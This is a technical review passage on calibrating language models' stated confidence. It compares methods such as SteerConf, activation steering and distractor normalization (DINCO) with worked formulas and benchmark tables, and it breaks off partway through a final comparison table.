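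This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' results, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement and still be poorly calibrated. On misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.350, which is lower than the 0.445 from agreement but still very high. Training on human feedback helps explain why agreement did so poorly. This training rewards the preferred answer and doesn't reward matching how often each answer is right, so the model concentrates probability on one answer. Tian and colleagues show that this training worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities.

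The choice of questions matters at least as much, because a model that states high confidences everywhere will have a much higher ECE on questions it often gets wrong. Something like this probably happened with GPT-4. Its ECE was 0.024 on trivia, but when Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, had it answer grade-school maths problems without showing any working, its ECE was 0.535. (Tian and colleagues mention squaring the gaps in their definition of ECE, so the two values may not be strictly comparable.)

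Xiong and colleagues found that methods with access to token probabilities were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than methods without that access. The AUROCs in their example were 0.605 and 0.522, both too low to be much use. Better prompts lowered ECE considerably but didn't solve this problem, and they helped stronger models less.

Sampling several responses did improve discrimination. Xiong and colleagues suggest weighting each sampled answer $\hat{Y}_i$ by its stated confidence $C_i$, so that the confidence in answer $Y$ is

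$$C(Y) = \frac{\sum_{i} C_i \, [\hat{Y}_i = Y]}{\sum_{i} C_i},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the sample gave that answer and 0 otherwise. If a model answers Paris with 0.9, Paris with 0.8 and Lyon with 0.6, the confidence in Paris is $1.7/2.3 \approx 0.74$, slightly above the plain share of 0.67. The formula has an odd property. If every sample says Paris, the result is 1, even if the model stated a confidence of only 0.5 each time.

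Another of their rules ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order of the guesses. It chooses the probabilities $P$ that best fit the rankings, assuming the model lists guess $u$ above guess $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$. If Paris comes above Lyon in three lists out of four and there are no other guesses, Paris gets 0.75. This makes sense if models are better at ranking their guesses than at giving each one a number.

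### Words and the people who read them

In the table, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well when they stated their confidence in words as when they gave a single number. But readers disagree about what the words mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the confidence in a sentence as a spread of values, using a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average confidence is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the sum $\alpha+\beta$ measures how closely readers agree.

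To correct overconfident sentences, Yeh and colleagues fit a curve on labelled data that maps the average confidence readers infer from a sentence to observed accuracy. The correction changes this average but not how much readers agree. For example, if readers' interpretations of a sentence follow Beta(8, 2), the average is 0.8. If such sentences are right only 60% of the time, the target becomes Beta(6, 4). The program looks up hedging phrases that readers interpret in roughly that way, and a language model rewrites the sentence with them. Yeh and colleagues report that this lowered calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for fitting. The phrase list was based on interpretations by language models, so people may interpret the phrases differently.

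A model may also choose a word that expresses too much certainty, even when the right word follows from the question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts whose facts made an answer possible but not certain, and the model stated the possibility as fact in 33 of them. It got all 150 prompts with a certain answer right, but a model that always sounds certain would also get those right.

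### What happens inside the model

Work on model internals suggests that models often contain information about whether their answers are right that their stated confidence fails to reflect. In Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while simple classifiers trained on its internal activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token. Because the classifiers learned from labelled answers, their results show that the activations contain the information but don't show that the model uses it.

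The model seems to form its confidence before anyone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a representation of confidence appears while the model writes the answer, and that the model retrieves it later to state a number. This representation explains a good deal of variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities don't explain. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probability, which fits Kim and Kang's finding that the two can rank the same answers differently.

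Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in the activation space of models with seven or eight billion parameters. One predicts how often the model gets a question right, and the other predicts the confidence it will state. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so a change along the accuracy direction would barely affect the stated confidence. This suggests that the two signals are unrelated but doesn't prove it, because two classifiers with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions.

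With a different way of estimating the directions, the similarity depended on the prompt. It reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, and fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. This would favour asking for the confidence in a separate call, but the measurement comes from a base model, and Tian and colleagues' results for a second turn suggest the opposite. The measurement also doesn't settle whether reasoning first helps, since Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models stated better confidences after long reasoning.

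Another explanation for overconfidence is that a model's stated confidence depends too little on its answer. Miao and Ungar cite a 2026 paper by Seo and colleagues, as does Cacioli, that identifies this as a driver of overconfidence and proposes retraining to correct it. Anyone with black-box access can test for this by replacing the answer. If a model states 90% confidence in "Paris" as the capital of France, it should state much less for "Lyon".

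Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, took questions that two three-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly, swapped in the correct answer and asked the models for their confidence again. Sometimes it rose and sometimes it hardly changed, but often it fell sharply, leaving the model less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one.

Researchers used the cases with sharp falls to find the parts of the model that inflate confidence. Keeping about 3,000 internal connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The important parts were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

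### Changing the internal signal

To test whether these signals cause the stated confidence, Zhao and colleagues changed the ten most important parts only while the model was stating its confidence. They either overwrote the parts with an average activation or shifted them by an adjustable amount. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model and intervention | ECE | Brier score |
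|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overwritten | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best shift | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overwritten | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shift with the best Brier score | 0.063 | 0.146 |

The improvements are large enough to show that these parts have a causal role. For Llama, the intervention with the lowest ECE didn't have the lowest Brier score. Accuracy can't explain this, because the answers were already fixed. Overwriting probably pushed the confidences toward the average accuracy and erased some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

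Miao and Ungar shifted activations along the direction for stated confidence. On competition maths problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% without any shift to anywhere between 18% and 86%. Shifting while the model was also solving the problem lowered its accuracy, so they use two runs. The model solves the problem normally in one run, and in the other the program reads the internal accuracy signal and shifts the stated confidence to match it. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

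Cacioli retrained Gemma to state the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. The planned version used only questions whose most common answer was right, which left almost no examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. An unplanned second attempt used all the questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. The retrained model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% nearly every time. It was right on 22.3% of the answers at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, so its confidence was off by about 18 percentage points at both ends. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points.

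All these interventions need the model's weights. With only a prompt, one can still ask for lower confidence.

### Five instructions, from very cautious to very confident

SteerConf asks each question five times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt simply requests an answer and a confidence. The cautious version adds that the model is making important decisions and should avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence. The very cautious version also says to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The other two prompts encourage higher confidence.

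The five stated confidences $c_1, \dots, c_5$ have an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $A$ is the share of the five answers that match the most common one, the final confidence is

$$c = \mu \cdot A \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}.$$

Suppose the model answers 15 with confidence 0.5 under the very cautious prompt, and answers 12 under the other four with confidences 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Then $\mu = 0.8$, $A = 0.8$ and $\sigma \approx 0.155$. The last factor is $1/(1 + 0.194) \approx 0.84$, and the final confidence is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.84 \approx 0.54$.

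Every factor is at most 1, so the formula can only lower the average stated confidence. This improves calibration when a model is overconfident and can hurt it otherwise. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average ECE over seven datasets fell from 0.107 to 0.072, and its AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.811. Llama 3 was already fairly well calibrated on business ethics questions, and its ECE there rose from 0.078 to 0.136.

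It is fairer to compare SteerConf with five samples of one ordinary prompt, because the two take the same amount of compute. Averaged over five datasets, SteerConf had a lower ECE than agreement among such samples, both for GPT-3.5 (0.117 against 0.187) and for Llama 3 (0.075 against 0.139). Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.754 against 0.730 for GPT-3.5 and 0.745 against 0.652 for Llama 3. On grade-school maths, however, agreement among samples separated GPT-3.5's right and wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.927 against SteerConf's 0.856.

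Most of the effect seems to come from one of the five prompts. Without step-by-step reasoning, the very cautious prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 points, depending on the dataset, while the cautious prompt lowered it by less than two points. The confident prompt also lowered it slightly on all seven datasets, the opposite of the intended effect. A version with fewer prompts might work nearly as well.

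SteerConf's way of choosing the answer is harder to defend. It picks one of the five prompts based on where the final confidence falls between the lowest and highest of the five stated confidences, then returns that prompt's answer, even if another answer was more common. A low final confidence leads to an answer from a cautious prompt. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.4%. When Zhou and colleagues used a majority vote instead, accuracy was 66.8% and ECE was almost the same (0.129 against 0.126), but AUROC was lower (0.721 against 0.751).

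As with rewritten questions, some of that extra AUROC may come from flagging errors that the method itself caused, here by picking worse answers when confidence is low. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared SteerConf with averaging the confidences in the same five responses, using three models and three sets of maths problems. SteerConf was less accurate in all nine combinations, by 2 to 12 points, and had a higher AUROC in eight. The majority vote is the better choice for anyone who cares about the answers.

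### Learning how much each stated confidence is worth

Xu and colleagues keep SteerConf's five prompts and replace its fixed formula with one fitted on labelled data. A stated 0.9 may mean something different under a cautious prompt than under a confident one, so the method first adjusts each confidence $q_\ell$ from prompt $\ell$:

$$\tilde{q}_\ell = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_\ell + s \cdot \text{logit}(q_\ell))}}, \qquad \text{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

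The number $b_\ell$ corrects for the prompt, and the positive number $s$ stretches or shrinks all the confidences. The adjusted confidences then count as evidence for the answers. With $m$ distinct answers, the evidence for answer $a$ is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\eta}{m+1} + \sum_{\ell \,:\, a_\ell = a} w_\ell \, \tilde{q}_\ell,$$

where $w_\ell$ is a fitted weight for each prompt and $\eta$ is a small amount of evidence shared out equally at the start. The method also has a "null state", meaning that none of the answers is right. It collects the doubt that the model expressed:

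$$\alpha(\emptyset) = \frac{\eta}{m+1} + \beta_0 + \gamma \sum_\ell w_\ell (1 - \tilde{q}_\ell).$$

Here $\beta_0$ and $\gamma$ are fitted too. Each answer's probability is its share of the total evidence. (These shares are the average of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two possibilities and gives the method its name.)

For simplicity, we can score the five responses from the SteerConf example with unadjusted confidences, every weight and $\gamma$ set to 1, $\beta_0$ set to 0 and $\eta$ set to 0.3. The answer 12 gets $0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.6$, the answer 15 gets $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$, and the null state gets $0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1$. The total is 5.3, so the probabilities are about 0.68 for 12, 0.11 for 15 and 0.21 for the null state. The null state works much like a "none of the above" option in a prompt, except that the program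 fills it in after the model responds.

The last step fits another curve that maps the winning answer's share to the observed accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, this step reduced ECE from 0.428 to 0.028.

The full method had a lower ECE than SteerConf in all nine combinations, as one would expect from a method that learns from labelled answers. A more informative comparison is with a simpler version that ignores the stated confidences. This version counts how often each answer appeared, with fitted weights for the prompts, and then applies the same last step. It had a lower ECE than the full method in four of the nine combinations. Averaged over all nine, the simpler version had an ECE of 0.038 and a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.039 and 0.121 for the full method.

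The stated confidences added very little in most cases once the method could use agreement between answers and labelled data for rescaling. They helped most for Gemma-2-9B on maths problems with large, awkward numbers, where AUROC rose from 0.784 to 0.827. A majority vote over five ordinary step-by-step answers was more accurate than the full method in six of the nine combinations. For Qwen on the same maths problems, the majority vote was 55.9% accurate and the full method 44.6%.

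### Reasoning models and frontier models in 2026

Newer models still state confidences within a narrow range. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths training problems. The models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

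Evidence on the largest models is less detailed. Cacioli reports earlier tests of seven frontier models, in which stated confidence failed a validity check in every model. This is a reason to distrust percentages obtained by simply asking for them, but a pass-or-fail check doesn't measure how large the calibration error was. The interventions on internal signals all used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so it's unclear whether the same mechanisms operate in frontier models.

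Even training with a reward for good calibration may not widen the range of confidences a model states. In the September paper, training Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC. The model had shifted its confidences among a few common values without getting better at giving lower ones to wrong answers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

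This happens because this kind of training learns only from confidences that the model states. If the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses to a question, training almost never reinforces 0.4, even if 0.4 would earn a better reward. The paper proves that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it.

It also gives a lower limit on the cost. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states a confidence within $\delta$ of $p$ only a fraction $m$ of the time, the expected Brier score is at least

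$$p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m).$$

For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.24. A model that never states a confidence below 0.8 is off by at least 0.4, so its expected score is at least $0.24 + 0.4^2 = 0.40$.

CalibSFT, the paper's remedy, shows the model a wide range of confidences before the reward-based training starts. Each example's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3, so the targets still average 0.6 over all its responses. The examples include the same number of responses at each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.

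## Comparing confidence across competing answers

Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and the model states 60%. In a new conversation, the user asks about 1990, and the model again states 60%. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use this example of incoherent confidence in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives the general rule that average confidences in mutually exclusive answers should total at most 100%, and exactly 100% if the answers cover every possibility.

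Someone who asked only about 1980 would have no reason to be suspicious, because a better-informed model might also state 60% for that year. But the better-informed model might state only 10% for 1990, so asking about both years shows that the first model's 60% isn't based on knowing anything in particular about 1980.

Even without knowing when the actor was born, one can also show that the incoherent confidences are too high, because lowering both from 0.6 to 0.5 improves the Brier score in every case. If one of the two years is right, the sum of the squared errors falls from $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ to 0.50. If neither is right, it falls from 0.72 to 0.50.

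### Lettered options and "none of the above"

Earlier work had found that models are better at comparing answers than at judging one alone. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter, even on questions about common misconceptions.

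Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer option, and it improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

Choosing among listed options, though, only requires a model to identify the most plausible one. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether a model could also recognize when none of the others was right. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and the probabilities for that option became much less well calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

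They had more success asking about one answer at a time. On an equal mixture of right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model was worse at judging its own answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, whose mistakes were presumably more obvious.

Showing the model alternative answers helped it judge whether a given answer was correct. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked the model whether a particular one was correct. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the list might contain James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and the model would be asked whether James Monroe was the correct answer.

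Showing the model a list of its own sampled answers significantly improved P(True) on short-answer tasks, but helped less with maths solutions and computer code. The list shows which other answers are possible and how often the model gave each one. The experiments don't separate these two kinds of information, so some of the gain may come from agreement among samples rather than from considering alternatives.

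### Dividing by the total confidence

In Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), Wang and Stengel-Eskin compare answers outside the prompt. They ask the model for its confidence in each candidate separately, then use the total to correct its confidence in the main answer.

It rests on a hypothesis called suggestibility, that a model becomes more confident in a claim just because the claim appears in the prompt, especially on topics it has little information about. This needn't be irrational, since a person who knew nothing about the actor might also take a specific birth year in a question as a hint.

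If the hypothesis is right, models should give a higher total confidence on questions they get wrong. A well-calibrated model's total would instead be near 1 when its candidates include the right answer and near 0 when they don't. A model with firm misconceptions would have similar totals in both cases.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, the trivia set used in many of the earlier experiments. For each question, they summed P(True) over ten candidate answers. The mean and median totals were both higher when the model's answer was wrong, as the hypothesis predicts. But some wrong answers had totals near 0, and many right ones had totals above 1. GPT-4.1 showed the same trend on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for frontier models.

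To turn this into a correction, let $f^{\text{lat}}(c)$ be the model's hidden confidence in a claim $c$, and suppose that asking about the claim multiplies this by a bias $\beta(c)$:

$$f^{\text{VC}}(c) = \beta(c)\, f^{\text{lat}}(c).$$

Here $f^{\text{VC}}$ is the confidence we can observe, either a stated number or P(True). Now take a set $C$ of claims of which exactly one is true, such as all the possible birth years. The key assumption is that the bias is about the same for every claim in the set, because they all depend on the same knowledge. If the hidden confidences add up to 1, then

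$$\beta(C) \approx \sum_{c \in C} f^{\text{VC}}(c), \qquad f^{\text{lat}}(c) \approx \frac{f^{\text{VC}}(c)}{\beta(C)}.$$

If 1980 and 1990 were the only possible years, the total would be 1.2 and each year would get 0.5.

The method never divides by less than 1. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.3 in its answer and 0 in all the alternatives on the list. Dividing by 0.3 would raise its confidence in that answer to 1, even though the right answer may be missing from the list.

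Dividing confidences by their total is the right correction only if the bias is multiplicative. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite a different explanation from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in which a model combines every judgement with the same prior. Suppose four answers have hidden probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the prior pulls each halfway toward 0.5. The observed confidences are then 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which total 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives the leading answer 0.4, which is much further from 0.7 than the uncorrected 0.6.

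### Finding distractors and weighting them

The list cannot cover every possible answer, so it should contain the alternatives most plausible to the model. DINCO uses the answers the model is likely to write. Wang and Stengel-Eskin find these with beam search, because repeated sampling would mostly return the same few. Beam search keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and ends with several different complete ones.

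Hosted models usually don't offer beam search. If they return the most likely tokens at each position, a program can take the beginning of the main answer, replace the next token with a likely alternative, and have the model finish the new answer. If they return only text, the program has to ask the model for a list of candidate answers.

A list made in any of these ways can contain duplicates, or answers that don't compete with the main one. An entailment model supplies two weights to deal with this. For a distractor $c$ and main answer $c_0$,

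$$w_{\text{unique}}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c' \in C} P(c' \text{ implies } c)},$$

$$w_{\text{contra}}(c) = \frac{P(c_0 \text{ contradicts } c) + P(c \text{ contradicts } c_0)}{2}.$$

If two distractors mean the same thing, each gets a uniqueness weight of about 0.5, so together they count once. A distractor that merely rewords the main answer gets a contradiction weight near 0. If $w(c)$ is the product of a distractor's two weights, the weighted total is

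$$T = f^{\text{VC}}(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} w(c)\, f^{\text{VC}}(c),$$

and the normalized confidence is $f^{\text{VC}}(c_0) / \max(1, T)$.

Suppose the main answer has a confidence of 0.9. One distractor has a confidence of 0.8 and a combined weight of 1, and another has a confidence of 0.6 and a combined weight of 0.5. The weighted total is $0.9 + (1 \times 0.8) + (0.5 \times 0.6) = 2.0$, so the normalized confidence is $0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45$.

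The last step averages this with self-consistency, because the answer a model is most likely to write isn't always the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions. If three of five answers agree, counting the main answer itself as one of them, the final confidence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45) = 0.525.$$

In one real example, the question was what Carla (actually Kara) has in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun", with a P(True) of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickled gherkins. The gherkins counted for only about half because the list also included a jar of pickles, and "a secret weapon" hardly counted because it could be a gun. The weighted total was 5.91, and dividing by it lowered the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17.

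The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the revised confidence of 0.17 is arguably too low. But the original confidence of 1.00 was not very informative either, because the model gave the competing answer about gherkins the same score.

### Results with ten calls

Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave each method that uses repeated calls a budget of ten. DINCO used five distractors and five samples, while self-consistency used ten samples. The table gives ECE followed by AUROC. The first five models were tested on trivia questions and the last two on SimpleQA.

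| Model | P(True) | Self-consistency | Normalized P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
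| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

DINCO had better ECE and AUROC than self-consistency for every model. For Qwen3-8B, self-consistency still did worse even with 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

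The two halves of DINCO seem to correct each other. For Qwen3-8B, their average has a much lower ECE than either method alone. If self-consistency was overconfident throughout, the normalized confidences must have been too low on average, since combining the two reduced ECE to 0.097. The results for Qwen3-32B also suggest that normalization can overcorrect. Normalization divides each confidence by at least 1, so it can never raise one, yet ECE rose from 0.153 to 0.194. Some confidences had probably become too low.

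Some of the low ECE may therefore come from errors that happen to cancel, which might not cancel with other models or questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, normalization alone had an ECE of 0.084, and averaging it with self-consistency raised this to 0.177. The improvement in AUROC over self-consistency is more convincing, because shifting all the confidences up or down can't produce it.

The probability of the answer text was competitive with DINCO on SimpleQA, and it needs only one answer. For Gemini, its ECE of 0.098 and AUROC of 0.773 were almost the same as DINCO's. For GPT-4.1, it ranked answers slightly better than DINCO, with an AUROC of 0.800, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.263. On trivia, DINCO's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.062 across the four smallest models.

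On questions from biomedical experts, DINCO lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE to 0.071, from 0.120 with self-consistency, and raised AUROC from 0.727 to 0.822.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also applied the method to biographies, which they split into separate factual claims. The model writes distractors for each claim, such as "Barack Obama was born in Kenya" for the claim that he was born in Hawaii. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.162 with self-consistency to 0.076, but AUROC stayed about the same (0.771 and 0.767). Gemma's ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.172, but normalization alone lowered it further, to 0.123.

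With a budget of ten calls, DINCO uses more computation than drawing ten samples because it also has to rate the distractors. The difference was 32% for Qwen3-8B on trivia. Asking for the rating in the same conversation that produced the distractor cut this to 10%. With this change, ECE stayed similar for the four smallest models, but AUROC fell for all of them, and Gemma's dropped from 0.817 to 0.772.

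### Too many confidences near 1

Confidence is saturated when a model gives the same few values, usually near 1, to most of its answers. This limits how well a user can filter answers with a threshold. On trivia, Qwen3-8B gave so many answers a P(True) of 1 that even the strictest threshold would accept 24% of its wrong answers. Normalization can separate these answers because only some have plausible alternatives.

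Wang and Stengel-Eskin report the share of question pairs to which each method assigns different confidences. It was 0.670 for P(True), 0.734 for self-consistency with ten samples, 0.832 with 100 samples and 0.998 for DINCO. A high share doesn't prove much alone, since adding random noise to every confidence would also make nearly all pairs differ. But DINCO also had a higher AUROC, which suggests that its extra distinctions help separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

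Saturation also limits what normalization can recover. Suppose two answers have hidden confidences of 0.7 and 0.3, and the bias multiplies both by 5, giving 3.5 and 1.5. The model can't report a confidence above 1, so it reports 1 for both. Dividing by the total then gives each answer 0.5, and the difference between them is lost.

### Where the method fails

DINCO works less well when it uses only the model's text, without token probabilities. In this version, the model lists the candidates in one response and then states its confidence in each one separately. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, ECE was 0.161, better than the 0.220 from self-consistency. The Brier scores were almost identical at 0.251 and 0.252, but DINCO's AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for self-consistency, so self-consistency would have been better for choosing which answers to check.

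One problem with normalizing confidence is that when a model fully accepts every candidate, the result is just 1 divided by the number of candidates. In one published example, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 2 (the right answer was 3), then stated a confidence of either 80% or 100% in every whole number from 1 to 10. The normalized confidence in its answer was 0.10, which is reasonable for a guess. With five distractors instead of nine, it would have been about 0.17, even though the model would have had no more information about the answer.

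Stated numbers aren't always this uninformative. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used them instead of P(True) for Qwen3-8B on trivia, with distractors from beam search, DINCO still had an AUROC of 0.857. The GPT-4.1 experiment used a different model, harder questions and another way of finding distractors, so we can't tell which of these made the stated numbers less informative. Gemini's text-only results on SimpleQA were also better, with an ECE of 0.079 and an AUROC of 0.697, though self-consistency had a higher AUROC of 0.748.

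The entailment weights matter a lot. Without them, the ECE of normalized P(True) for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, and DINCO's rose from 0.097 to 0.130. DINCO's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.810. This makes sense because, without the weights, every rewording of the main answer counts as evidence against it. The choice of entailment model mattered much less, since four small models gave DINCO similar results.

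Weighting distractors does not correct a wrong confidence in one of them. In a biography of the actress Kalki Koechlin, Qwen3-8B gave a P(True) of 0.07 to the claim that she played Chandni in *Chandni Chowk to China*, but 1.00 to the same sentence with some stray asterisks. The garbled copy lowered the confidence in the main claim from 0.49 to 0.33. Without the copy, it would have been about 0.48.

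DINCO also doesn't help much when the model is very confident in a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer a confidence of 1 and every alternative 0, the total is 1 and normalization changes nothing. Averaging with self-consistency doesn't help either if every sample repeats the mistake.

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use a simpler normalization without entailment weights or self-consistency. They compute

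$$\text{NormP}(a) = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{P(d_k)/\tau}},$$

where $P$ is P(True), the $d_k$ are distractors, and $\tau$ is a number chosen for each model. For Llama-3.2-3B, this lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.065.

With the published $\tau$ of 0.7 for this model and four distractors, the formula can't give a confidence above about 0.51. Even an answer with a P(True) of 1 and distractors at 0 would get only $4.17/(4.17 + 4) \approx 0.51$. A small model that gets about half its questions right could therefore have a low ECE largely because its confidence can't go much higher than that. Hedna and colleagues use the result as a training target for stated confidence, but anyone using it directly would need to check how well it fits easier questions.

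### Rating candidates together or separately

A prompt that asks for several guesses with probabilities also compares competing answers, and it takes only one call. However, a model can make the probabilities in one response add up to 1 by simple arithmetic. It might give 1980 a probability of 0.6, 1990 a probability of 0.3 and 1985 a probability of 0.1 even if it has no information about the actor. If we ask about each year in a separate conversation, the model can't adjust its ratings to fit one another. A total of 2.5 would then show that the ratings are too high overall, which we couldn't have seen from the single list.

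The text-only version of DINCO without self-consistency allows a direct comparison. It takes the candidates from a prompt that asks for several guesses, discards the probabilities in that response, and asks about each candidate again. On SimpleQA, this lowered ECE from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini. Brier scores also improved, from 0.337 to 0.270 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.511 to 0.262 for Gemini. AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.632 to 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and rising from 0.566 to 0.595 for Gemini. Rating the candidates separately therefore made the models much less overconfident but didn't make wrong answers much easier to identify.

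Putting alternatives in the prompt can help, as the gains from "brainstormed ideas" show. That prompt asked about only one answer, so the model didn't have to make a set of probabilities look coherent. Wang and Zhang describe another approach, T3, for multiple-choice questions. The model writes an argument for each option, then reads all the arguments and rates the options together. It can still make its numbers add up, but it has to consider the case for each option first.

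The review also covers a method that tests whether a model sticks with its chosen option. After the model chooses, the program replaces that option's text with "all other options are wrong" and asks again. If the model still chooses that option, it is rejecting the alternatives as well as preferring its original answer. The method combines this result with the entropy of sampled answers to calculate a confidence. But the replacement works much like "none of the above", which the models in the 2022 experiments chose too rarely. A model with the same tendency could switch away from a correct answer and get too low a confidence.

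## How the methods compare, what they cost and how to combine them

The experiments in the earlier sections use different models, questions and baselines, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. In June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods under the same conditions on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four sets. Three sets were open-ended: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). The fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). They had the models reason step by step and drew five samples for methods that needed them.

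The table shows average results for the methods closest to those in this reference.

| Method | Open-ended: AUROC | Open-ended: ECE | Multiple-choice: AUROC | Multiple-choice: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| Confidence in words | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.199 |
| Two guesses with confidences | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| Full distribution | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
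| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.809 | 0.110 |
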